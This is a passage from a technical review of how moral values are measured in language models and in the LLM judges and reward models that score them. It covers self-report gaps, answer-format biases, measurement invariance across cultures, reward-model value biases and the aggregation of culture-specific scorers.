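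Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations don't always mean bad measurement. The Apgar score for newborns combines five signs that need not rise and fall together, and ethics may be similar, since a model can be honest and unkind. A composite score can therefore be valid even if its parts don't correlate. But when the parts can move separately, an optimizer could raise the total while one of them gets worse.

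### Stated and enacted values

Another test of a value questionnaire is whether it predicts choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two language models wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers turned these into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that represent different values. Ten models and 47 people chose among the actions and also filled in a standard value questionnaire. The correlation between how important respondents rated the ten values on the questionnaire and how often they chose them was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

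Both figures are imprecise because each is based on only ten values. A correlation of 0.32 then has a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Testing ten models adds little precision because their choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99. People were also somewhat inconsistent, giving the same answer 69% of the time when a question came up twice in a session.

Huang and colleagues attribute the models' uniformity to alignment training, but the answer options may also contribute. Individual people differed greatly, with correlations between them ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, yet their average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the models'. If the action representing power in a family dispute is usually bad advice, most respondents will avoid it whatever they think of power, and the profile will partly reflect the questions rather than the respondents' values.

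The study also gave four models a task closer to a scorer's by asking them which of the four actions best reflected a given value. They were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for two experts on a sample of 50 questions. Models can therefore recognize an action that fits a value even if their questionnaire answers are a poor guide to their choices. However, the correct answer was the action that a language model had written to reflect the value, so the test may favor other language models.

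Questionnaires designed for humans may not suit language models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about chatbot habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers fell into five traits. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. An ensemble of three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

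| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-reports were highly reliable, with items within each trait correlating closely, but they barely predicted how people rated the models. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it slightly below average on guardedness, while people rated it far above average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this mismatch, because those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78.

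Responsiveness, meaning how well a reply adapts to and engages with the user, shows a possible method effect. The models' self-reports correlated more strongly with the LLM judges' ratings than with human ratings. If a single shared trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.32, but it was 0.18. With only 25 models, this could be chance, and Contreras calls it suggestive. It is still a reason for caution when validating an LLM judge against another measure that comes from an LLM.

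The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges apparently equated verbosity with length much more than people did, so training a policy to lower their verbosity ratings would mostly teach it to write less. The study covered assistants' habits rather than moral values, but its judges did the same job as a moral scorer.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites two other projects in which correlations between models' values and behavior were mostly below about 0.3. In its own tests, twenty models chose between pairs of legitimate actions, and their rank order stayed similar across roles, topics and languages, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This is evidence of reliability, but answering habits that differ between models but are unrelated to values would also keep the order stable.

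### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. The team used a 50-item personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, and reversed the scores of items worded in the opposite direction, so that a consistent respondent would average about the same on both kinds of item. The difference between the two averages, which they call agree bias, was close to zero on average for about a million people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's agree bias was not statistically significant, though it was higher than that of 89% of people.

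Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated the test with 56 models and a simple equation:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is the respondent's bias toward one end of the scale. k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones, the estimates are

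θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured equals 2b. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "I tell the truth even when it is awkward" and to "I lie to avoid awkward moments". Its honesty estimate is 3, the midpoint, and its bias, b, is +1. On a questionnaire with only the first kind of item, its honesty score would be 4.

F and R should be negatively correlated across respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people but +0.68 in models. If F and R vary equally, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues estimated this share at 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but didn't disappear. It ran in both directions, with some models tending to disagree with everything.

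These studies cover personality and attitudes to risk, with the model as respondent. The problem could also affect LLM judges that decide whether an answer meets a criterion, because agreeing is an easy default there too. The MoReBench reward described earlier has some protection because it subtracts the share of faults from the share of good features, so a judge that said yes to everything would give every answer 1 − 1 = 0. With a rubric listing only good features, the same judge would give every answer full marks.

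### Separating a moral stance from the word "yes"

When a model answers "yes" to a moral question, it picks a verdict, a word and usually a position on the page at the same time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models to separate these influences. Counting different reasoning settings, the study covered 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

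The basic method is to ask a question in two opposite forms. Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve of the lie?" 30% of the time, and yes to "Do you oppose the lie?" 20% of the time. It supports the lie with probability p₊ = 0.3 on the first form and p₋ = 0.8 on the second. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.1

bias = p₊ − p₋ = −0.5

so the model is nearly neutral about the lie but strongly drawn to "no".

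Switching the order of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" printed first, and Huang's figures imply about −0.49 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the pull toward whichever word comes last.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B reveals another component of the bias, a preference for the affirmative verdict regardless of the question. GPT-5.6-Luna had a yes/no bias of only −0.08, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42, the largest of any configuration. An auditor who only flipped the question would have rated it among the best models. Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in Sonnet 4.5 and lowered Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict to 0.22.

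Biases like these are hard to detect on clear cases. Huang models the two answers as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where θ is the model's stance as measured by graded ratings, m is the bias, and s is how gradually its answers change. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a neutral model gives 0.88 and 0.12, while a model with a stance of 0.8 gives more than 0.99 both times. A validation set like ETHICS, which excludes contested cases, could therefore miss a large bias.

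The models in this study were respondents, not scorers, but the effect comes from the answer format, which many scorers share. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, the reward depends on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". A constant pull toward "yes" would not change how answers rank on this measure, but it could push borderline answers over the threshold for a confident yes, which earns the full reward.

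Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and used judge models to record which course of action each one chose. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and the recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings. Identifying a stated decision is evidently much easier for a judge model than assessing whether it was right.

### Testing whether choices form a ranking

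If a model weighs values against each other, its choices should fit a consistent order. Someone who judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this property, called transitivity. Each model repeatedly chose the worse of two moral violations, drawn from seven kinds that included physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The tests used six levels of severity and two presentation orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

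The team applied three standards:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking predicted the more probable choice in every pair.
- In 8 sets, one ranking predicted choices that all had a probability of at least 90%.
- In 13 sets, the model could have been drawing at random from several consistent rankings.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the structure is partial and unstable, but it is far from random. Seven violations form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, only 0.24% of sets would fit a single ranking (7!/2²¹), compared with the 60% observed. The instability is the more serious problem, because reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

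Averaging can hide cycles in a model's preferences. Suppose that in one set of choices, care beats loyalty with probability 0.9, loyalty beats sanctity with 0.7, and sanctity beats care with 0.6. In another set, the cycle runs the other way: loyalty beats care with 0.6, care beats sanctity with 0.8, and sanctity beats loyalty with 0.6. On average, care beats loyalty (0.65), loyalty beats sanctity (0.55) and care beats sanctity (0.60), so the averages rank care first, loyalty second and sanctity third, although neither set has that ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's real choices, four of the five models appeared to have a stable hierarchy with physical harm as the worst violation. For Gemini, the averages passed the several-rankings test although none of its 12 separate sets did.

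The team read the probabilities from the first word of the answer, with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering might do better. The result matters most for judges that compare answers in pairs, as when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a policy compare its own moral arguments. A scorer that returns one number per text can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but its ranking may still not be sensible.

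### Reporting each kind of evidence separately

Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to keep ratings, choices and free text separate. A model first rates possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chooses between them with the options presented in both orders, then writes its own answer. They ran 35 configurations of open models on 5,144 situations from four datasets. They count a result as supported only if every dataset had enough usable answers and the effect didn't depend on any single dataset. They treat missing answers as missing, not as neutral.

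Seventeen configurations gave usable ratings and choices, and in ten of them the ratings predicted the choices by this standard. The median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. Profiles of the ten Schwartz values based on ratings correlated at 0.73 with those based on choices, but only at 0.43 with those based on free text. A separate value questionnaire barely correlated with free text (0.04, from 14 configurations).

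In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, then chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and finally wrote about legal options and safety in free text. Averaging the three profiles would hide these shifts. STONIC therefore reports "ratings predict choices" as a separate claim and makes no claim about free text where the evidence is insufficient.

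Models also strongly preferred their own written answers to the prepared ones. All 17 configurations with enough data showed this preference, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. It may reflect consistency, since a model that recommends a course of action should go on preferring it. But it is a concern when a policy grades its own outputs, because the grade may measure familiarity as well as merit.

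### Evidence about the scorers themselves

STONIC builds its free-text profiles with scorers that differed greatly on individual texts. ValueLlama found no value in 47% of the answers, while FULCRA found several values in 96%. Yet all five scoring setups ranked the models in nearly the same order, correlating at 0.97 or higher with the main setup. Chetvergov and colleagues explain that every ranking includes the same measure of agreement between ratings and choices, which doesn't depend on the scorer. The similar rankings therefore don't validate the scorers' labels.

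Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked people how similar sample texts from two value-labelled datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, were to their own thoughts. If a text is labelled "tradition", people who value tradition should rate it as more similar. This held for only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts.

Small samples may account for part of the mismatch. Han and colleagues used about 46 people per item in their own benchmark, and at that sample size a true correlation of 0.3 reaches significance only about half the time. The benchmark is also prone to false positives. It tests 520 items against ten values, and 549 of those 5,200 correlations passed its threshold, when about 220 would pass by chance.

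The two approaches also measure different things. On 91 STONIC answers, FULCRA agreed well with annotators about which values a text expressed, which it can do even if the people who hold a value don't identify with the text. A developer needs labels like the annotators' to make a chatbot mention tradition, but needs the kind that Han and colleagues collected to make it speak for traditional people.

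A judge's scores for different traits often rise together, but that alone doesn't prove a method effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined halo, the tendency to rate someone highly on everything after a good overall impression, in essay scoring. Raw correlations between traits were about 0.48 to 0.79 for LLM judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for one group of trained human raters. Much of this correlation is real, since good writers tend to be good at several things. After statistical adjustment, the LLM judges' correlations averaged 0.26. The same human raters' adjusted correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so comparisons between studies are unsafe.

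Experiments that edit the text avoid this difficulty. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to give the same verdict when an edit leaves the construct intact and a different verdict when a small edit alters it. An honesty judge's verdict should not change with tone, for example, but should change when adding "not" makes a true sentence false. The researchers also trained simple models on only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that relies on surface cues, like the earlier one that looked for "to be frank", could match about as many labels.

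Correlations also depend on which texts the judge scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that reliability is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose the error variance is 1 and the quality of a model's ordinary answers has a variance of 4. The reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If training makes the answers more alike and the variance in quality drops to 0.5, the same judge with the same error variance has a reliability of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. More of the remaining differences in score are noise, so an optimizer that keeps selecting on them gains less true quality for each point of score.

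## Studies across cultures and languages

A scorer can work well within each language and still treat languages unequally. If an honesty scorer took half a point off every Hindi answer, it would still rank Hindi answers correctly, and its scores would correlate with human ratings of those answers just as well. Detecting the problem requires comparing groups. The human checks on Kaleido couldn't compare countries because the people who gave their own views all lived in the United States.

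### What invariance requires

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition of measurement invariance, which Meredith published in 1993. A set of scores X is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every possible score, every level y and every group g. Here ξ is the construct and F is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know how much a person respects authority, learning their nationality should tell us nothing more about the score they will get. For a moral-value scorer, the "person" is a text, and g might be its language.

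The definition requires equal scores for equal levels of the construct, not for equivalent texts. A faithful translation of an honest answer is just as honest, so it should get the same honesty score. But advice to open a colleague's gift on the spot may be polite in one country and rude in another, so a valid politeness scorer should score it differently in each.

Researchers usually test invariance with a factor equation for each item i:

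Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, the loading λᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of ξ, and εᵢ is noise. There are three main levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same items measure the same constructs in every group.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how the construct relates to other things in each group.
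- **Scalar, or strong:** the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare group averages.

Some psychologists add a strict level, at which the noise also has the same variance everywhere.

Suppose that a questionnaire measures respect for authority with four items on a scale from 1 to 5. Each item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1, and the average person in both groups has ξ = 0. In group B, however, the translation of one item makes "obey" sound like "grovel", and people at every level of respect answer it half a point lower. The group averages are then

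A: (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.000

B: (3 + 3 + 3 + 2.5)/4 = 2.875

Group B appears to respect authority less, although the two groups are identical. If individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each group has 1,000 people, the false difference is about four standard errors, which most researchers would report as a clear finding. A larger sample would make the difference look more certain.

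A difference in loadings distorts the spread of scores. If the fourth item has the right intercept in group B but a loading of 0.5, the group averages still match. But someone one unit above average scores 3.875 instead of 4, and someone one unit below scores 2.125 instead of 2, so group B looks more moderate than it is.

### How well human questionnaires travel

Moral-value scorers borrow many of their categories from questionnaires for people, and some of these questionnaires fail across cultures. Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi with the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, the questionnaire's five-factor model worked well in Western samples but failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. Another study also did not find invariance between Iran and the United States.

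The second version, MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality (similar treatment or outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). It performed better than the first version in 19 countries, in languages that included Arabic, Japanese and Russian. Its developers tested it with several methods, including one that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts between groups. Some scales are still weaker than others. In *The immorality of too much money*, which used the MFQ-2 in 20 nations, the internal consistency of the care items (how closely they vary together, up to 1) was 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium, while that of the purity items was 0.68 in both.

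Even a good questionnaire can show real moral differences between cultures. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries endorse purity and loyalty least, and that people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco endorse both much more. A scorer that ignored purity would therefore leave out more of some people's morality than of others'.

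Measurement invariance has been harder to establish for the World Values Survey, which many tests of AI models use. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes trying to test the survey's index of self-expression values across countries, but there was so much non-invariance that his statistical models never converged. Researchers also found that the related index of emancipative values isn't invariant across countries, though its pro-choice values component may be comparable. *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes* examined another of the survey's scales in 59 countries. Partial scalar invariance, which lets some intercepts differ, held for 27 of them, and a more lenient method raised this to 35.

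### The dispute over invariance tests

Some researchers doubt that these failures matter. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends, not from people understanding the items differently. For example, if 50% of a country agrees with one yes-or-no item and 60% with another, the two can correlate at up to 0.82. If 95% agrees with the second item instead, the highest possible correlation is 0.23, even if everyone understands both items perfectly. A country with lopsided opinions can therefore fail an invariance test for purely mathematical reasons.

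Welzel and his coauthors would instead judge an index by its links to the variables it should predict in theory. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) includes a reply from Welzel, who complains that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to discard constructs with strong links to external variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, make three objections to Welzel's argument. First, they say he gives too little reason for treating an index of values as formative, meaning that its parts define it and needn't correlate, as with the Apgar score. Second, versions of factor analysis for ordered answer categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. Third, checking an index against other variables across countries already assumes that the index is comparable across those countries.

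Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) share some of Welzel's concern about applying single tools too narrowly, but argue in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that a valid measure can still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer both critiques in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the fixed-ends problem.

Welzel's tolerance seems reasonable for describing countries. In the example above, a false difference of 0.125 would barely affect a comparison between countries a point apart, and the index would still correlate with other variables almost as expected. This is worrying for an optimization target, because an optimizer can exploit the offset even when external correlations look fine. The fixed-ends problem still applies to the many moral scorers that return probabilities, which are bounded at 0 and 1. If such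 a scorer fails an invariance test, researchers should examine the texts before calling the failure cultural bias.

### Which values reward models favor

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLM judges and two trained reward models on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to real users' questions, with the two answers leaning toward opposite sides of a survey statement. The answers also varied in style, including length and warmth, independently of their values.

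With no information about the user, all six models favored secular answers, which gave God little importance, showed little national pride and did not call for more respect for authority. The models also leaned moderately toward self-expression, but differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents classified, 41% held traditional and survival values, the opposite of the combination the models favored. Only 29% held secular and self-expression values.

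GPT-4o might write better secular answers, in which case the models could be rewarding quality. Human checks of the core items included quality comparisons and found 98.6% of the samples valid, so a difference in quality probably doesn't explain the whole result. A preference for secular answers becomes a measurement error when a developer interprets the score as how good an answer is for any user.

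Telling the models about the user helped only partly. With a full profile of about 200 value statements and four style preferences, the best model chose the right answer 75% of the time. The relevant statements alone were nearly always enough to choose correctly, partly because the team kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with that information. When a user's values and style preferences pointed to different answers, the models chose the preferred style more often, by about 33 percentage points.

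### The same content in different languages

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested invariance more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They took 100 questions about cultural knowledge in each of ten languages, translated the answers into all ten, and scored every version against the original question. Scores for the same content varied considerably with the language of the answer. The better reward models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent, and two favored English.

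Some of the penalty for switching languages in this design is legitimate, because a person who asks a question in Korean has good reason to prefer an answer in Korean. Translating the question along with the answer would fix this flaw. A preference for English answers to non-English questions is harder to justify.

The team also edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. One edit changed the central cultural fact, which should change the score. Others removed explicit cultural labels, reworded sentences or switched the language, which should affect it much less. The best models followed this pattern, but the weaker ones responded more to the surface edits than to the change of fact.

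These failures carry over to optimized outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 different reward models. A reward model's accuracy on their cultural benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the trained policies' performance on cultural tasks, while its accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. A developer who checked only the translated benchmark would have learned little about which reward model to use.

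### Values inherited from the base model

Most reward models begin as general language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the starting model's leanings persist after training on human preferences. They studied ten reward models built on two language model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

The researchers give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the complete answer. Because they try every token instead of sampling, the top-ranked one is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer. They then look up where words from established psychological word lists fall in the ranking. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning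 relationships ("love", "friends").

Across 27 prompts about the best things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 prompts about the worst things, as expected if the rankings reflect values. On average, the top ten answers for Gemma included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

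The reversal matters because a model might just favor certain words. On a second word list, based on moral foundations, Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher than Llama-based models did, both when ranking the best things and when ranking the worst. Those differences are therefore much weaker evidence about values.

To find the source, the team compared the original language models. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the same words showed the same split, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also treated the difference between the two models as a reward. Since training on a reward r multiplies an answer's probability by a factor of exp(βr), where β is the strength of optimization (1/λ in the earlier notation), one can work backward:

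r(x, y) = (1/β) log[π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

This is the reward that would turn model π₁ into π₂. Very unlikely tokens can produce huge ratios, so the team weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. When the reward was calculated for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" prompt, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol.

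The team also trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. In runs of different sizes, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. That figure may not hold for other models. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another team's reward models, a large gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

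One-word answers are a narrow test, and nobody can say whether "love" or "freedom" is correct. But if two scorers learn from the same human choices and still disagree systematically, their scores partly measure something other than those choices. Agreement between scorers built on the same base model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### A threshold for claims about culture

Researchers often place a language model on a cultural map by giving it survey questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that nobody should interpret such a position until it passes a test for noise. For each model m and question q, they calculate

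NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the average answers of different models vary. A ratio above 1 fails, because the noise is then larger than the differences the researchers want to interpret.

The team tested 12 models on ten questions, and 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question failed. GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Every model that the team could place still landed in the self-expression half, so the finding of a Western lean is better supported than any model's exact position.

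The threshold is strict because it adds the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise. If σ_seed is 0.6, σ_prompt is 0.8 and σ_culture is 1.2, the ratio is (0.6 + 0.8)/1.2 = 1.17, which fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, and the ratio is 0.83, which would pass. The threshold also applies to a single answer, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise. On the other hand, σ_culture depends on which models are in the study, so adding one outlier model could make all the others pass.

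Nguyen and Ahmad call the ratio a validity criterion but also say that it actually checks reliability. They asked all their questions in English, so they did not test invariance across languages. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven of their models in Russian as well. Only the rank order held steady, so researchers could compare two models' Russian scores, but not one model's Russian score with another's English score.

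These two studies treat models as respondents. The same check would work for a scorer, by testing whether rewording its instructions changes the scores more than they differ between texts.

### How a small offset grows

Suppose a policy answers a question about raising children in either a secular or a religious way, with equal probability. The two kinds of answer are equally good, and the scores for each have a standard deviation of 1, but the scorer adds δ = 0.2 to secular answers. The scores overlap so much that a secular answer outscores a religious one only 56% of the time.

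Under training with a KL penalty of weight λ, the odds of a secular answer are multiplied by exp(δ/λ), so their share becomes

1/(1 + exp(−δ/λ))

| Optimization | KL divergence (nats) | Secular answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 59% |
| Training, λ = 0.3 | 5.6 | 66% |
| Training, λ = 0.1 | 50 | 88% |
| Training, λ = 0.05 | 200 | 98% |

The secular answers do not improve relative to the religious ones. The average score rises throughout training, and true quality might rise too, because training also favors the better answers of each kind. A developer who tracked only averages could miss that religious answers had nearly disappeared.

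An offset has this effect when texts from different groups are compared, as when answers to one question express different values, a policy can choose its language, or a filter applies one cutoff to a multilingual pool. If a scorer instead subtracts 0.2 from the score of every candidate answer to a Hindi question, the offset cancels, because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same question. If a filter keeps only texts that score above 3, the same offset of 0.2 lets through 0.26% of the favored group and 0.13% of the other, or nearly twice as many.

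### Reward models for particular cultures

One remedy is to train a scorer on the norms of particular cultures. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,600 norms and had language models turn them into realistic situations from 19 cultures without stating the norm. A language model graded candidate answers to each situation, and the team trained a reward model to prefer the higher-graded answer.

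The team compared its reward model with general reward models on CultureForest, a benchmark from another project. Choosing an answer at random scored 56.9. Using the team's larger reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the score to 60.2. With Skywork, a general reward model of the same size, the score was 56.0 for the best of 8 and 55.4 for the best of 16, so more selection slightly lowered the score.

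Reinforcement learning widened the gap. Training the language model Qwen3-4B against Skywork cut its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0, while training against the cultural reward model raised it to 57.6. Adding a second reward for identifying the relevant norm raised it to 60.3. Some of the drop to 24.0 may come from badly formatted answers, which Yuan and colleagues blame for a much smaller drop elsewhere in the study. The cultural reward alone did not improve the CultureForest score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, but it raised a weaker model's score by nearly 12 points.

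One example from the analysis suggests why general reward models perform poorly. At a workplace farewell in Germany, the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. One answer advised doing so, and another advised thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. The general reward models scored the second answer higher, which is polite but breaks the norm.

On the team's own test set, the cultural reward model helped most where the original policy had missed the norm, and made answers worse where the policy had already identified it clearly. Language models graded both that test and the training data, so CultureForest is the better evidence.

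Zhang and colleagues trained LLM judges to write out culturally specific criteria before choosing an answer. The accuracy of a judge based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of their benchmark. Much of this gain may come from the training data, since an existing method reached 75.5% when they retrained it on the same data.

### Giving weight to minority preferences

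Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each country. They start from a general reward model and use it to sort that country's preference data. Their method drops most pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators. Each remaining pair gets the weight

W = min(exp[(r₊ − r₋)/β], 1)

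where r₊ and r₋ are the general model's scores for the answers that the annotator preferred and rejected, and β here controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair counts 0.37 if the general model scores the preferred answer one point lower than the rejected one, and only 0.05 if it scores it three points lower. The aim is to learn subtle local preferences without learning errors or extreme opinions.

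The method raised an older, small reward model's average accuracy on seven countries' preferences from 58.6% to 63.4%. Ordinary training on each country's full data reached 62.1%, so the method added 1.3 points over ordinary training. Its largest gain over ordinary training was nearly seven points, for Mexico. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger model, the best version of the method beat ordinary training by only 0.15 points on average.

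The weighting also limits how far a country's model can depart from the majority. On pairs where annotators disagreed with the general model, the tuned models matched the annotators only 29% of the time. Training on the disagreements without weights raised this to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%. Some of those disagreements are surely noise, but a strong disagreement could also reflect a deeply held local value, and the formula gives it the least weight. Oh and colleagues warn that countries contain minorities of their own, and that their data is all in English, including the data from Chile and Mexico.

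### Why separate scorers are hard to compare

Using a different scorer for each culture creates a new problem. Reward models usually learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry equation:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. The size of the differences depends partly on how consistently the annotators chose. Each scorer therefore has its own zero and its own unit, like a questionnaire whose intercepts and loadings differ between groups. If a Chilean model gives one answer 1.3 and a Canadian model gives another 0.9, this doesn't show that the first answer suits Chileans better than the second suits Canadians. A single model for many cultures can have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues compared answers only within the same situation, so their training doesn't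 fix how scores for one culture relate to scores for another.

The problem becomes practical when a developer needs one answer for everyone. Suppose three countries' models score two answers:

| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Country C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Adding the scores selects P, although two of the three countries prefer Q. People in Country A may feel strongly about the question, or the country's model may use a wider range of numbers, and the scores can't show which.

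In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses personalized reward models as a jury instead of adding scores. Each model ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. She mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change the result, and language models often produce near-copies. Rankings remove the need for a common scale, but they discard any real information about how strongly people feel. Freedman finds that the voting rule and the makeup of the jury can substantially change which answer wins. She tested the method with simulated annotators from three centuries, defined by weights on the six MFQ-2 foundations, so the results don't show how well it would represent living people.

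A developer also can't use a jury to determine whether a chatbot serves Chileans as well as Canadians, because that requires scores that are comparable between the two groups. The developer could ask annotators in both countries to rate the same answers and use those ratings to align the two scales. This works only if the answers have the same true quality for both groups, or if the developer knows how their quality differs between the groups.

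## Game-playing agents steered by a moral scorer

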